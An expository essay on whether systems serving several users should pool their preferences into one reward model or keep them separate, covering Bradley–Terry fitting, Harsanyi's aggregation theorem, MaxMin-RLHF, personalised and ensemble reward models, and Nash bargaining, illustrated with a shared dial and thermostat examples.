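# Serving several users with one optimiser: when to pool their preferences and when to keep them in competition

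## Several users, one learned model, one optimiser

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system uses people's choices to work out what they want. Most people would struggle to score a summary out of a hundred, but they can easily say which of two is better. Given enough such comparisons, a program can fit a formula that predicts how much people will like any outcome, including those nobody has compared. A second program can then search for the outcome with the highest prediction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) traces the method through OpenAI's InstructGPT (the forerunner of ChatGPT) and Meta's Llama 2. Engineers have applied the same idea to building temperature.

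With one user, the aim is to find what that person likes best. The aim is less clear when several people have to live with the result. If they ultimately want the same outcome, the system can merge their choices and treat them as one person with more data. If they want different outcomes, merging their choices settles the dispute by calculation, often on terms nobody chose. *Users* are the people whose preferences the system ought to serve; depending on the field, researchers also call them annotators, agents or principals.

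### From comparisons to an outcome

The process begins when a user sees two options, a and b, and picks one. For a chatbot, the options are two answers to the same question. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (Adachi, Chau and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a committee choosing a conference city. Its members would find it hard to place Rio de Janeiro in a ranking of a hundred cities, but easy to say whether they would rather go to Rio or Tokyo.

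Next the system fits a *preference model*, a function u that gives every option a number, its utility. The usual link between choices and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the chance that a user picks a over b depends only on the gap between their utilities:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(a) − u(b))))

With a gap of zero, each option has a 50% chance of winning. Option a wins 73% of the time with a gap of 1 and 95% of the time with a gap of 3. To fit u, the system adds a penalty of log(1 + e^(−(u(winner) − u(loser)))) for each recorded comparison and adjusts u to make the total as small as possible. The penalty is about 0.05 if u puts the winner 3 points ahead and about 3.05 if it puts the winner 3 points behind. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of anybody's utility, because only gaps enter the formula. Adding 100 to every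 utility leaves the predictions unchanged. Language model researchers call u a reward model, and elsewhere it is often called a surrogate.

The formula has only one u. When a thousand people supply the comparisons, the standard method combines them all and fits u to the combined set, which is the most common form of *pooling*. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, points out that the fitting objective drops the index recording who made which choice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, state the assumption behind that omission, which is that annotators are interchangeable and their disagreements are noise around a shared truth.

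An *optimiser* then looks for the outcome with the highest u. A program can try every setting on a thermostat, but a language model can produce too many answers to list, so developers use reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. In the idealised solution that Halpern and colleagues give, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βu), where β sets how strongly the optimiser favours high scores. If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring one becomes 1.1 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 150 times as likely at β = 50. A mistake in merging users' preferences that changes the scores only slightly can therefore determine which answer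 people get.

Bayesian optimisation suits problems where each trial takes a lot of time or money. It estimates the unknown function and how uncertain that estimate is, then tries a point where a high value is still plausible. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) applies this method to preferences of several hidden types. Its equations apply equally to a mixed population and to a single person whose priorities shift with context.

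### Does everyone have to get the same thing?

Users share an outcome when one thermostat heats a room, one policy binds a group, or a company ships one model with the same habits to all its customers. Knowing each user's preferences perfectly does not remove the conflict between them. The heating system in *Enhancing personalised thermal comfort models with Active Learning for improved HVAC controls* (2023) learns separately for each occupant how likely they are to want the room cooler, warmer or unchanged at temperatures from 24.5°C to 28°C. It then picks the setpoint that falls within the most occupants' comfort ranges, so an occupant whose range excludes it stays uncomfortable even if the system has learned her preferences accurately.

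*A Comprehensive Survey about Thermal Comfort under the IoT Paradigm* reports that preferred temperature has a standard deviation of up to 2.6°C among people at rest, and that several engineers think one thermostat is unlikely to suit everybody. Giving each person their own heating or cooling device removes most of the conflict. *Decoupling Office Energy Efficiency From Employees' Well-Being and Performance* reviews experiments by Pasut and colleagues, who sat students on heated and cooled chairs in a chamber at 16°C, 18°C and 29°C and found that the chairs made 92% of them comfortable over a range of temperatures. *The effects of a novel personal comfort system on thermal comfort, physiology* describes two participants who chose similar personal heating when the room was between 17°C and 21°C but quite different heating between 21°C and 25°C, a difference they would have had to settle if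 they had shared one thermostat.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) proposes the same remedy for chatbots. Users may want a technical idea explained in one sentence, with worked examples, in formal notation or by analogy. One product can serve them all, since nobody has to read anybody else's answers. Developers can train a small add-on to the model for each user, or put a note of the user's tastes before the question. This works as long as an answer affects only the person who asked for it. Gârbacea would also keep a common set of safety rules for all users. The content of those rules is a shared outcome, like the temperature of a room with one thermostat, so users who disagree about it can't each have the rules they prefer.

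### Allied and opposed users

Users who share one outcome are *allied* if some outcome x* maximises every user's utility, so that u_i(x*) ≥ u_i(x) for every user i and every available x. They are *opposed* if no such outcome exists. Adachi and colleagues, who study social pressure in group votes, call an outcome like x* a "trivial social consensus". In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) treat opposition as the general case for any machine that assists several people.

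An *aggregation rule* is the formula that turns several people's utilities into one choice. It might maximise the average utility, the utility of the worst-off user, or something in between. Philosophers and economists have argued for generations over which rule is right, but the choice can fairly be called "trivial" for allied users because it doesn't change the result. Since x* gives each of them the most they can get, it also gives the largest average, however the users are weighted, and the largest minimum.

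The definition depends only on the top of each utility function. Allied users may want x* for unrelated reasons and to very different degrees, and two committee members can rank 98 of 100 cities identically but still be opposed because they swap the top two. Specialists in evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by mutation and selection, measure conflict similarly. *Proven Advantage of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms for Problems with Different Degrees of Conflict* (2024) uses binary strings of length n and two objectives that agree in n − k positions and conflict in the other k. The degree of conflict is k, the number of positions in which the two ideal strings differ.

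### A dial and two users

Suppose Ruth and Karim share a dial that runs from 0 to 1, and x is its setting.

In case A, Ruth's utility is −(x − 0.5)² and Karim's is −10(x − 0.5)². Both like 0.5 best, but Karim minds ten times as much when the dial is set elsewhere. Any sum of their utilities with positive weights is a negative number times (x − 0.5)², so it also peaks at 0.5. Their recorded choices would still look quite different. If each had to choose between 0.5 and 0.9, the Bradley–Terry formula gives Ruth a 54% chance of picking 0.5 and Karim an 83% chance.

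Much of what researchers model as difference between annotators has this form. Liu and colleagues describe a family of models that multiply one common utility by a personal reliability number, which makes everyone in the model allied if those numbers are positive. Raj does something similar with PRISM, a public dataset in which about 1,500 people judged chatbot answers, by giving each rater a personal slope and offset for converting a shared model's score into that rater's own 0–100 scale. Compared with a single conversion for everyone, this reduced the typical error in predicting ratings by 8.58%. The share of pairs that the model ordered correctly stayed at 68.34%, because a positive slope cannot change which option ranks higher. These results don't show that PRISM's raters are allied, since the method starts from one shared ranking and cannot give anyone a different favourite except by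 reversing it.

Allied users can disagree about particular pairs. Suppose Ruth keeps her utility from case A, and Karim's is now −(x − 0.5)² above 0.5 and −9(x − 0.5)² below it. Between 0.4 and 0.7, Ruth prefers 0.4, where she loses 0.01 rather than 0.04, and Karim prefers 0.7, where he loses 0.04 rather than 0.09. Both would rather have 0.5 than either setting. But if the dial breaks and only 0.4 and 0.7 still work, they are opposed even though neither's preferences have changed. Whether users are allied therefore depends on the available options as well as on their preferences.

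Case B gives Ruth −(x − 0.2)² and Karim −(x − 0.8)². The sum peaks at 0.5, where each loses 0.09 compared with their favourite. If the dial were set at one person's favourite, the other would lose 0.36, so the midpoint halves the total loss, and many people would call it a decent compromise. It is still a choice between them, since giving Ruth three times Karim's weight would move the peak to 0.35, where she would lose about 0.02 and he would lose about 0.20.

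The utilities alone are not enough to judge whether a loss of 0.09 is tolerable. For room temperature, *Humans-in-the-Building* (2024) adds an ideal for each user and a tolerance on either side of it. If the highest lower limit is below the lowest upper limit, the ranges overlap, and any temperature in the overlap is acceptable to everyone. Two users with ideals of 21°C and 23°C and a tolerance of 1.5°C each are, strictly speaking, opposed, but both would accept anything from 21.5°C to 22.5°C.

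Case C is harder. Ruth's utility is exp(−(x − 0.2)²/(2·0.1²)), a narrow bell curve that is 1 at her ideal and almost 0 a few tenths away. Karim's is the same curve centred on 0.8. At the midpoint each gets about 0.011, for a sum of 0.022, while the sum beside either ideal is almost exactly 1. An optimiser that maximises the sum therefore settles next to one person's ideal and leaves the other with almost nothing. Because the two peaks are equally high, the slightest imbalance in the data determines whose ideal that is. A rule that protects the worst-off user would choose the midpoint, where both get almost nothing. If the dial can move from day to day, taking turns is much better, with an average of 0.5 each.

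Whether the sum has one peak in the middle or two rival peaks depends on how far apart the curves are relative to their width. Améndola, Engström and Haase (2017), in *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures*, restate the old result that two equal bell curves add up to a single hump, at the midpoint, if and only if their centres are no more than two widths (standard deviations) apart. Ruth and Karim are six widths apart. If their curves had been three times as broad, the peaks would just have merged, and the midpoint would have given each of them 0.61, as it does for any two equal bell curves at the threshold. So for users like these, maximising the sum picks the midpoint only when it gives both of them at least three-fifths of their ideal.

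Ray and Lindsay's *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures* extends the two-width condition to several dimensions for curves of the same shape. When the shapes differ, an extra dimension can allow a compromise that a single dial does not. An example in Améndola and colleagues has two bell curves over a plane, centred at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which can represent Ruth's and Karim's preferences over two dials. Ruth's ideal is (1, 0), and she is fussier about the second dial; Karim's is (0, 1), and he is fussier about the first. The sum has a peak near each ideal and a third near (0, 0), where each gives way on the dial that matters less to them. There each gets about 0.6 of their best, for a total of about 1.2, compared with about 1 at either ideal.

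### Three positions and two errors

One position is to pool users' preferences by merging everyone's comparisons or scores into one preference model and maximising it. Another is to keep users in competition, with a separate model for each user or group, and to choose the outcome by a rule such as bargaining, voting or helping the worst-off. The third is to test first, then pool or separate depending on the result.

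Actual methods don't fit neatly into these categories. Raj blends each rater's own estimate with the population average, and gives more weight to the rater's own data the more raters measurably differ. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026), a self-described preliminary study, examined whether workers differed, then fitted separate reward models to groups of them and reported a better match to each group. Both test whether people differ, which is a looser test than whether they have different favourites, since Ruth and Karim in case A differ tenfold but want the same setting.

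A system can therefore err by pooling opposed users, which can turn out very badly for one of them, as case C shows, or by separating users who agree. In case A, Ruth would have to choose between 0.5 and 0.9 about 630 times before her preference was two standard errors from chance, while Karim would need about nine choices. If the system pools them, Karim's answers are enough to establish the preference for both. If it keeps them apart, Ruth's model is fitted only to her own near-random choices, and if these happen to put her favourite at 0.6, the system will seek a compromise between two people who agree.

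## The case for pooling users into one model

Pooling does no harm in case A because Ruth and Karim want the same setting. Defenders of pooling argue that a system should merge users' preferences even when they conflict, and give the optimiser a single function to maximise. Their oldest argument comes from welfare economics.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, asked how an impartial planner should rank outcomes for a whole society. His theorem concerns lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it with three premises:

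- Each user ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the average utility of the outcomes, each counted in proportion to its probability.
- The planner also ranks lotteries by expected utility, using a utility function W.
- If every user finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B, so does the planner, and if at least one user also finds A strictly better, the planner does too. Economists call this the strong Pareto principle.

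It follows that W is a weighted sum of the users' utilities:

W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x), with every weight above zero.

A coin toss shows why. In case C, setting the dial near 0.2 gives Ruth a utility of 1 and Karim almost nothing, and setting it near 0.8 does the reverse. Tossing a fair coin between the two settings gives each of them an expected utility of about 0.5. Suppose another outcome, z, gave each of them that same utility for certain. Both users would be indifferent between z and the toss, so the planner must be too. The planner values the toss at the average of W(0.2) and W(0.8), so W(z) must equal that average, with no bonus for treating the two users equally. The same reasoning applies to any outcomes and any odds, and a function that always matches such averages is a weighted sum of the users' utilities (plus a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking).

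People who value equality for its own sake will object, because the toss is certain to leave one user with nothing and z isn't. Greaves mentions equality as a principled reason to reject the third premise, at least for lotteries. Other critics reject the second premise, which implies that a planner who is indifferent between satisfying Ruth and satisfying Karim must also be indifferent to tossing a coin between them. Many people would find the toss fairer than giving Ruth the dial. The best reply is that a planner who gives up some expected satisfaction for equality will sometimes overrule everybody. If z gave each user only 0.45, both would prefer the toss, but such a planner could still choose z.

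### How much is Ruth's utility worth in Karim's?

Expected utility theory does not fix the zero or the unit of each person's scale. Tripling Ruth's utility in case B would not change her choices between lotteries, but it would move the peak of the equally weighted sum to 0.35, just as if the planner had given her triple weight. Other multiples would put the peak anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. The Pareto principle already rules out settings beyond the two ideals, so the theorem adds almost nothing for a single dial that somebody sets once.

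It is a stronger requirement when the planner has several decisions to make, because the weights have to stay the same across all of them. Suppose Ruth and Karim share a second dial, for lighting, and have the same ideals for it as in case B. If the planner gives Ruth triple weight on the first dial and Karim triple weight on the second, each loses 0.225 in total. Setting both dials at 0.5 would reduce each user's total loss to 0.18. Even someone who dislikes utilitarianism has reason to avoid a result that both users would reject.

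*A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008) examines the weight each user's utility receives in the sum. Harsanyi's original condition covered only cases where everyone was indifferent, so a weight could be zero or negative. The strong Pareto principle rules out both. The paper also shows that the weights become equal if the planner ignores which user has which utility. Even with equal weights, someone still has to choose the units for each user's utility. Greaves concedes that the theorem supports only a weighted form of utilitarianism.

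The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raise a different doubt, that a sum of Harsanyi's utilities may not be a sum of welfare. These utilities are numbers that represent a person's choices between lotteries, and a cautious person and a bold one might choose different lotteries even if they would benefit equally from every outcome. Greaves replies that before decision theory, words like "well-being" had no exact scale on which one benefit could be twice another. She thinks Harsanyi gave a vague word a precise meaning, and calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". Her reply concerns the scale for one person's well-being and doesn't settle how to compare two people's.

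A designer who needs a unit can adopt a convention, such as rescaling each user's utility to run from 0 to 1. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) credits Brandl (2021) with a theorem that leads to a sum of utilities rescaled in this way. In case A, rescaling erases the tenfold difference between Ruth and Karim. But it also makes the result depend on which options are available. If someone adds a setting that Karim would loathe, his range stretches to include it, and his preferences among the other settings count for less.

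### When users expect different things

Harsanyi also assumes that everyone agrees on the odds. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, drop that assumption and consider two gentlemen planning a duel. Each gives a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling it off and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Both will want to fight if each puts his own chance of winning above five in six. But their utilities add up to −4 whoever wins, and to 0 if they call it off. A planner who maximises the equally weighted sum must therefore forbid the duel, which violates the Pareto principle when both men want to fight.

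Economists had already proved that clashes like this make Harsanyi's kind of aggregation impossible for people with different beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues attribute the impossibility to the Pareto principle. The two men agree only because their opposite tastes and contradictory beliefs cancel out, which the literature calls spurious unanimity. If the planner has to respect unanimity only about lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts, aggregation is possible. The planner then pools tastes and beliefs separately, using a linear combination of the users' utilities and a linear combination of their probabilities.

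People can also agree on a probability for incompatible reasons. *Bayesian social aggregation*, following Mongin and Pivato, calls this "complementary ignorance". Suppose a boiler fails only if its valve sticks and its pump stops. Ruth has seen the stuck valve and thinks there is a 10% chance that the pump has stopped. Karim has seen the stopped pump and thinks there is a 10% chance that the valve has stuck. Both put the chance of failure at 10%, so the planner would have to respect any preference they share on that basis, even though their combined evidence makes failure certain. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* proposes counting unanimity only under beliefs that society can consider reasonable, and again arrives at separate sums for tastes and beliefs. The debate is still open. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that when people hold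 a range of probabilities instead of a single number, a variant of the Pareto principle can conflict with their tastes even if they all hold the same range.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proposes letting people bet on their beliefs. In its example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, each of whom gets a utility of 20 from half a cake and 30 from a whole one. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot promises Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each of them expects 27, rather than the 20 from splitting it. A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities cannot carry out that promise. With equal weights, it would always split the cake, because splitting gives a total of 40 and giving it all to one person gives 30, whatever the colour. Critch and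 Russell prove that any robot with fixed weights leaves at least one of the two expecting less than the bet would give them.

The proposed solution is to keep a single objective but shift its weights over time towards the user whose beliefs have better predicted what the machine observes. If the users share their beliefs, the weights don't change and the objective is the one given by Harsanyi's formula. By the same standard, a machine serving the two duellists should let them fight, which is a good reason to hesitate before adopting the standard. Differences in belief matter little when users choose between room temperatures they have felt, but more when raters favour a chatbot's answer because of what they expect to happen if people believe it.

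### What comparisons leave open

A designer can derive a weighted sum of users' rewards without planners or lotteries. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) divides users into types, each with its own reward function. Comparisons reveal only the differences between rewards, so the designer can add a different constant to each type's rewards without changing any prediction. Since these constants are arbitrary, a sensible aggregation rule should rank the options in the same order whatever their values. Proposition 3.1 states that only an affine rule, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, does this.

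Suppose Ruth's scores for options a and b are 6 and 3, and Karim's are 1 and 3. Ruth will pick a about 95% of the time and Karim about 12% of the time. Adding 5 to both of Karim's scores does not change those percentages.

| Rule | Original scores: a, b | Karim's scores raised by 5: a, b |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | **7**, 6 | **12**, 11 |
| Max-min (the lower score) | 1, **3** | **6**, 3 |
| Nash welfare (the product) | 6, **9** | **36**, 24 |

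The sum favours a in both columns. Max-min and Nash welfare switch from b to a, although neither user's preferences have changed.

In the general proof, Shirali and colleagues observe that the starting levels are arbitrary, so the difference in aggregate score between two options can depend only on how much each type gains or loses between them. Under mild conditions such as continuity, only linear functions behave like this. Strictly speaking, "affine" is a little too narrow, because the exponential of a weighted sum isn't affine but ranks the options in the same order as the sum itself.

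Economists already knew a closely related result. The independence axiom of expected utility theory says that mixing each of two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change which is better. D'Aspremont and Mongin show that when a planner ranks lists of users' utilities, this axiom is equivalent to requiring that the ranking stay the same when any user's zero point shifts or everyone's utilities are rescaled by the same factor. So somebody who rejects Harsanyi's planner can still arrive at a weighted sum by accepting that nobody knows where each user's zero lies.

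But the common unit depends on an assumption about people. Shirali and colleagues use the same formula to turn every type's reward gaps into choices, so a user who chooses more consistently must have stronger preferences. Ruth may instead be a more careful rater. If her choices respond twice as sharply to a given gap, her scores should be 3 and 1.5, and the sum would favour b by 4.5 to 4. Her comparisons would look the same under either explanation. Liu and colleagues describe models that use the second explanation for the same kind of data, by giving each person a reliability number.

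The proposition also needs a rich set of options and applies only to rules that depend solely on an option's own scores. If Ruth and Karim have an agreed fallback, such as leaving the heating off, the system can score each option by how much each of them gains over it. An arbitrary constant added to the scores raises the fallback's score by the same amount, so it cancels out. If the fallback is worth 0 to both in the original scores, max-min and Nash welfare pick b in both columns. The proposition therefore rules out applying either rule to raw model scores, but not helping the worst-off user once somebody has chosen a reference point.

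Shirali and colleagues favour weighting users equally because any other weighting would need a strong justification. Their argument supports maximising average reward, but standard training on everyone's merged comparisons instead ranks answers by Borda count, which can promote a compromise nobody favours. Finding the average reward requires some record of who chose what.

### More data for each estimate

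A system also has to estimate what its users want, and pooling gives it more data for each estimate. Suppose it takes n readings of the ideal dial setting from each of two users. Each reading equals the user's true ideal plus a random error with standard deviation σ, and the two true ideals are a distance d apart.

If the system averages each user's readings separately, the expected squared error for each user is σ²/n. If it averages all 2n readings together, the random part of the error falls to σ²/(2n). The pooled estimate centres on the midpoint between the two ideals, however, which is d/2 away from each, so the system has to add d²/4. Pooling is more accurate when

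σ²/(2n) + d²/4 < σ²/n, or equivalently d < σ√(2/n).

With σ = 0.3 and 50 readings from each user, pooling is more accurate than separate estimates when the users' ideals are less than 0.06 apart. This break-even distance is about 0.19 with five readings each and about 0.02 with 500, so pooling can be right early and wrong later. For two users whose ideals are 0.1 apart, the methods break even at 18 readings each. At five readings each, the expected squared error is 0.0115 for pooling and 0.018 for separate estimates. At 100 readings each, it is about 0.003 for pooling and 0.0009 for separate estimates. In case B the ideals are 0.6 apart, so separate estimates are better from the first reading.

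The break-even distance, σ√(2/n), is also the standard error of the measured difference between the two users. Pooling is therefore better exactly when the true difference is smaller than one standard error, which is too small to detect reliably. A designer who can't tell two users apart has good reason to pool them for now. Raj's method of blending each rater's own estimate with the population average avoids an abrupt switch between pooled and separate estimates.

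With many users, pooling lowers the average error if the standard deviation of their ideals is below roughly σ/√n, or 0.042 in the example with 50 readings. But unusual users can do much worse than the average. A user whose ideal is 0.2 from the mean has a squared error of about 0.04 under pooling, compared with 0.0018 from their own readings alone.

These figures measure how accurately the system estimates each user's ideal, and better estimates don't always lead to a better dial setting. If the system has equal numbers of readings from Ruth and Karim and chooses the average of their estimated ideals, it gets the same setting whether it pools or not. Pooling can change the setting if, for example, they take turns or the system uses a rule that singles out the user who seems worst off.

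### What annotators are for

Averaging people's judgments removes noise only if they are all estimating the same thing. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three reasons a developer might ask people to judge a chatbot's answers, and these reasons justify different ways of treating disagreement.

Annotators may serve as an *extension* of the designers rather than as users, judging thousands of answers as the designers would if they had the time. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category. Its developers wrote that they were aligning it "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and preferred annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. In such cases developers can settle disagreements between annotators by averaging or majority vote, because there is only one set of preferences to find.

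Annotators may instead supply *evidence*. Whether a chatbot has given the correct dose of a medicine is a question of fact, and merging judgements can help to answer it. Condorcet's jury theorem gives the classic reason. If each judge is right 60% of the time and they err independently, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. Coyne qualifies this for harm, because sometimes only people in a particular situation can see how an answer would hurt them, so a lone dissenter may be right.

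Evidence about a community's attitudes needs different treatment. Coyne's example is whether it is offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular songs. If 60% of people say yes, the finding is the 60–40 split, and reporting only "yes" would omit part of it. Averaging the answers into a percentage is useful here, but the developer would be wrong to treat the minority's answers as mistakes.

Finally, annotators may have *authority*, as a representative group with some right to decide. Coyne recommends this approach for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Majority rule is a natural starting point, partly because people who lose one vote may win the next. That reason doesn't apply to a group that loses every vote, so a developer who overrides its views by averaging needs to argue that this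 is fair and can't dismiss the disagreement as noise.

So averaging away disagreement is justified when annotators stand in for the designers or report on a fact, within the limits of the jury theorem. When annotators speak for themselves, a designer who wants to pool them needs something like Harsanyi's argument and must defend a choice of weights. Coyne finds minor cases of developers mixing these roles throughout the literature. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's annotators partly for agreeing with its researchers, but also asked them to assess their own ability to identify sensitive speech for different groups, which suggests that it wanted independent evidence from them. Coyne recommends separate training pipelines for separate qualities, so that a chatbot's tone could follow its designers' taste while a representative panel decided how it handles politics. The designer must still decide how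 much each quality counts when they conflict, and Coyne suggests using the same approach to work out who should settle that question.

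## The case for keeping users' preferences in competition

A weighted sum of users' preferences lets small gains to a large group outweigh a heavy loss to a small one. Keeping preferences in competition lets a developer see who loses from an outcome and gives the losers some protection or bargaining power.

### Helping the worst-off group

An influential version for language models comes from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. It needs a record of which annotator made each choice, and the developer must decide in advance how many groups there are. Each group starts with its own reward model, and the program then alternates between two steps:

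- For each annotator and each group, it multiplies together the chances that the group's model gives to the choices the annotator made. The annotator joins the group with the highest product.
- It refits each group's model to the comparisons from that group's current members.

Suppose an annotator has made ten choices. One model gives each choice a 70% chance, and the other gives each 50%. Multiplying the ten probabilities gives about 0.028 for the first model and 0.001 for the second, so the annotator joins the first group. Each annotator is assigned entirely to one group, even if their tastes lie between the two.

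Once the groups settle, the program trains one language model for everybody. In each round it estimates the average reward that each group's model gives to the current answers, finds the group with the lowest average, and updates the language model to raise that group's reward. If another group is then worst off, it gets the next update. The aim is to maximise

min over groups g of R_g(π) − β·D(π),

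where R_g(π) is group g's average reward when the language model behaves according to policy π, D(π) measures how far π has moved from the original model, and β sets the penalty for moving.

Max-min requires finding the worst-off group, which means comparing scores whose zero points the data don't determine. This difficulty underlies Shirali and colleagues' proposition against max-min. But a developer can train separate reward models without using max-min. *MPO* (2025) describes it alongside a common alternative, MORLHF, which combines the reward models using chosen weights.

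Chakraborty and colleagues first tried max-min on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, using it to continue film reviews. In 80% of the comparisons a program chose the more positive text, and in the other 20% it chose the shorter one. Training on a single pooled reward model produced positive but long-winded reviews, while max-min produced positive, short ones. But the two groups' preferences barely conflicted. The majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about mood, so a short, glowing review suited both. Pooling could still leave reviews long-winded because the penalty for moving away from earlier behaviour stops the optimiser short of the ideal, and the majority's larger weight then determines which quality improves most.

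In a larger test, GPT-4 played annotators from two groups with different tastes. With 30 training annotators from each group, the assignment procedure had placed everyone correctly after four rounds. Chakraborty and colleagues then measured how often GPT-4, judging by a group's tastes, preferred the newly trained model's answers to those of the original model, Tulu2-7B. They did this for three pairs of groups. These are the results for the group that was outnumbered when the data were unbalanced:

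| Pair of groups | Max-min | Pooled, equal groups | Pooled, outnumbered 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Second | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Third | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

Max-min beat the unbalanced pool by 10 to 15 points for the underrepresented group, and the other group did slightly better too. But the max-min models learned from equal groups, and simply pooling equal groups closed about half to four-fifths of the gap. The test used 50 prompts, so the remaining differences of 2 to 8 points could easily be due to chance. A developer who knows that one group is underrepresented could get much of the benefit by reweighting the data.

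The paper also contains an "impossibility result" showing that, under certain assumptions, pooled training leaves a group worse off than a model trained for that group alone would. The guaranteed shortfall grows as the group becomes more distinctive or makes up less of the data. This is a demanding comparison, because when groups are opposed, no shared policy, including the one max-min finds, can match a tailor-made policy for every group.

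### A model for each person, or a spread of models

Two people in the same group can still want different things, and Gârbacea would model them individually. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% want careful caveats, she argues, a model trained on the average will favour directness. Someone who wants caveats and is also in the minority on formality and detail will be poorly served on all three.

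Gârbacea's second complaint is that an average may suit nobody. She calls this "preference mediocrity" and compares it to making shoes in a single size. If tastes form separate clusters, their average can fall in the empty space between them. Both problems occur on Ruth and Karim's dial. Maximising the sum gives them a midpoint that neither likes best in case B, and gives one of them everything in case C. Gârbacea also invokes Arrow's theorem, the 1950 proof that no method of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. She concedes that these conditions don't carry over directly to reward models, so the theorem supports, but doesn't prove, her view that no way of combining preferences is neutral.

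A personal model has to learn from the few choices that one person makes. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduces how much it must learn about each user by describing them as a mixture of a few prototypes. If the dial had prototypes with ideals of 0.2 and 0.8, a user with weights of 75% and 25% would have an ideal of 0.35. Only the weights are personal. Everyone's comparisons help to fit the prototypes and a shared measure of how similar two answers are, so even a method for personal models pools a great deal.

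Chen and colleagues tested one version on summaries of Reddit posts, using data in which the majority always preferred the longer summary and the minority the shorter. After ten comparisons from each new user, the model predicted about 92% of their choices, compared with about 55% for an earlier personalised method. A subtler preference than length would probably take more than ten comparisons to learn.

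In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues train a small ensemble of weighted reward models whose disagreements match people's, without trying to work out who belongs to which group. If 60% of annotators prefer answer a to answer b, models with 60% of the total weight should score a above b. The error for a pair is the squared difference between these two shares, and an ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if its average error is at most ε. The number of models required grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however many annotators there are.

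Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one reward model at a time. They fit the first model to the vote shares and each later one to the remaining error, readjusting the weights each time. On a pair that splits 60–40, a single model that always sides with the majority has an error of 0.4², or 0.16. Two models weighted 0.6 and 0.4 have no error if the first sides with the majority and the second with the minority. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models had lower error on new prompts than could be achieved by any single model that fully backs one side of each pair. The gains tapered off at around six models.

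That comparison did not include an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which can also predict a 60–40 split. The ensemble is more useful if a developer wants to train several language models, each with a consistent point of view. Halpern and colleagues also prove that developers can drop the most extreme reward models without losing much calibration. Doing so would remove some viewpoints that most people reject, but it could also remove those of a small group with unusual but reasonable tastes.

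An ensemble can match how annotators split on every pair of answers without matching how often each answer is their favourite. Suppose half the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, so that every pair splits 50–50. An ensemble with half its weight on the ranking B, A, C and half on C, A, B would also split every pair 50–50. But half its weight would rank B first, although B is nobody's favourite, and none would rank A first.

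A developer can use the ensemble to show several answers side by side, merge them into a consensus statement, or let each user pick a model. If all users must get the same outcome, the developer can also draw one model at random, with probability proportional to its weight. For Ruth and Karim, a fair coin toss between 0.2 and 0.8 works well in case C, but in case B it doubles each user's expected loss, from 0.09 at the midpoint to 0.18.

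### Bargaining over the dial

A bargaining rule can choose the midpoint in case B and a coin toss in case C. The mathematician John Nash proposed the standard rule in 1950. As Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, set it out, a bargaining problem consists of the utilities that the parties can reach together and a *disagreement point*, which is what each gets if they fail to agree. Nash's solution maximises the product of their gains over that point:

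(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂), where neither gain is negative.

For a given total gain, the product is larger when the gains are more equal. Gains of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, while gains of 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.09. The rule also doesn't require an exchange rate between Ruth's utility and Karim's. Tripling her utilities, including her fallback, triples the product at every setting, so the best setting stays the same. However, if Ruth really does suffer three times as much as Karim, the rule gives her no extra weight.

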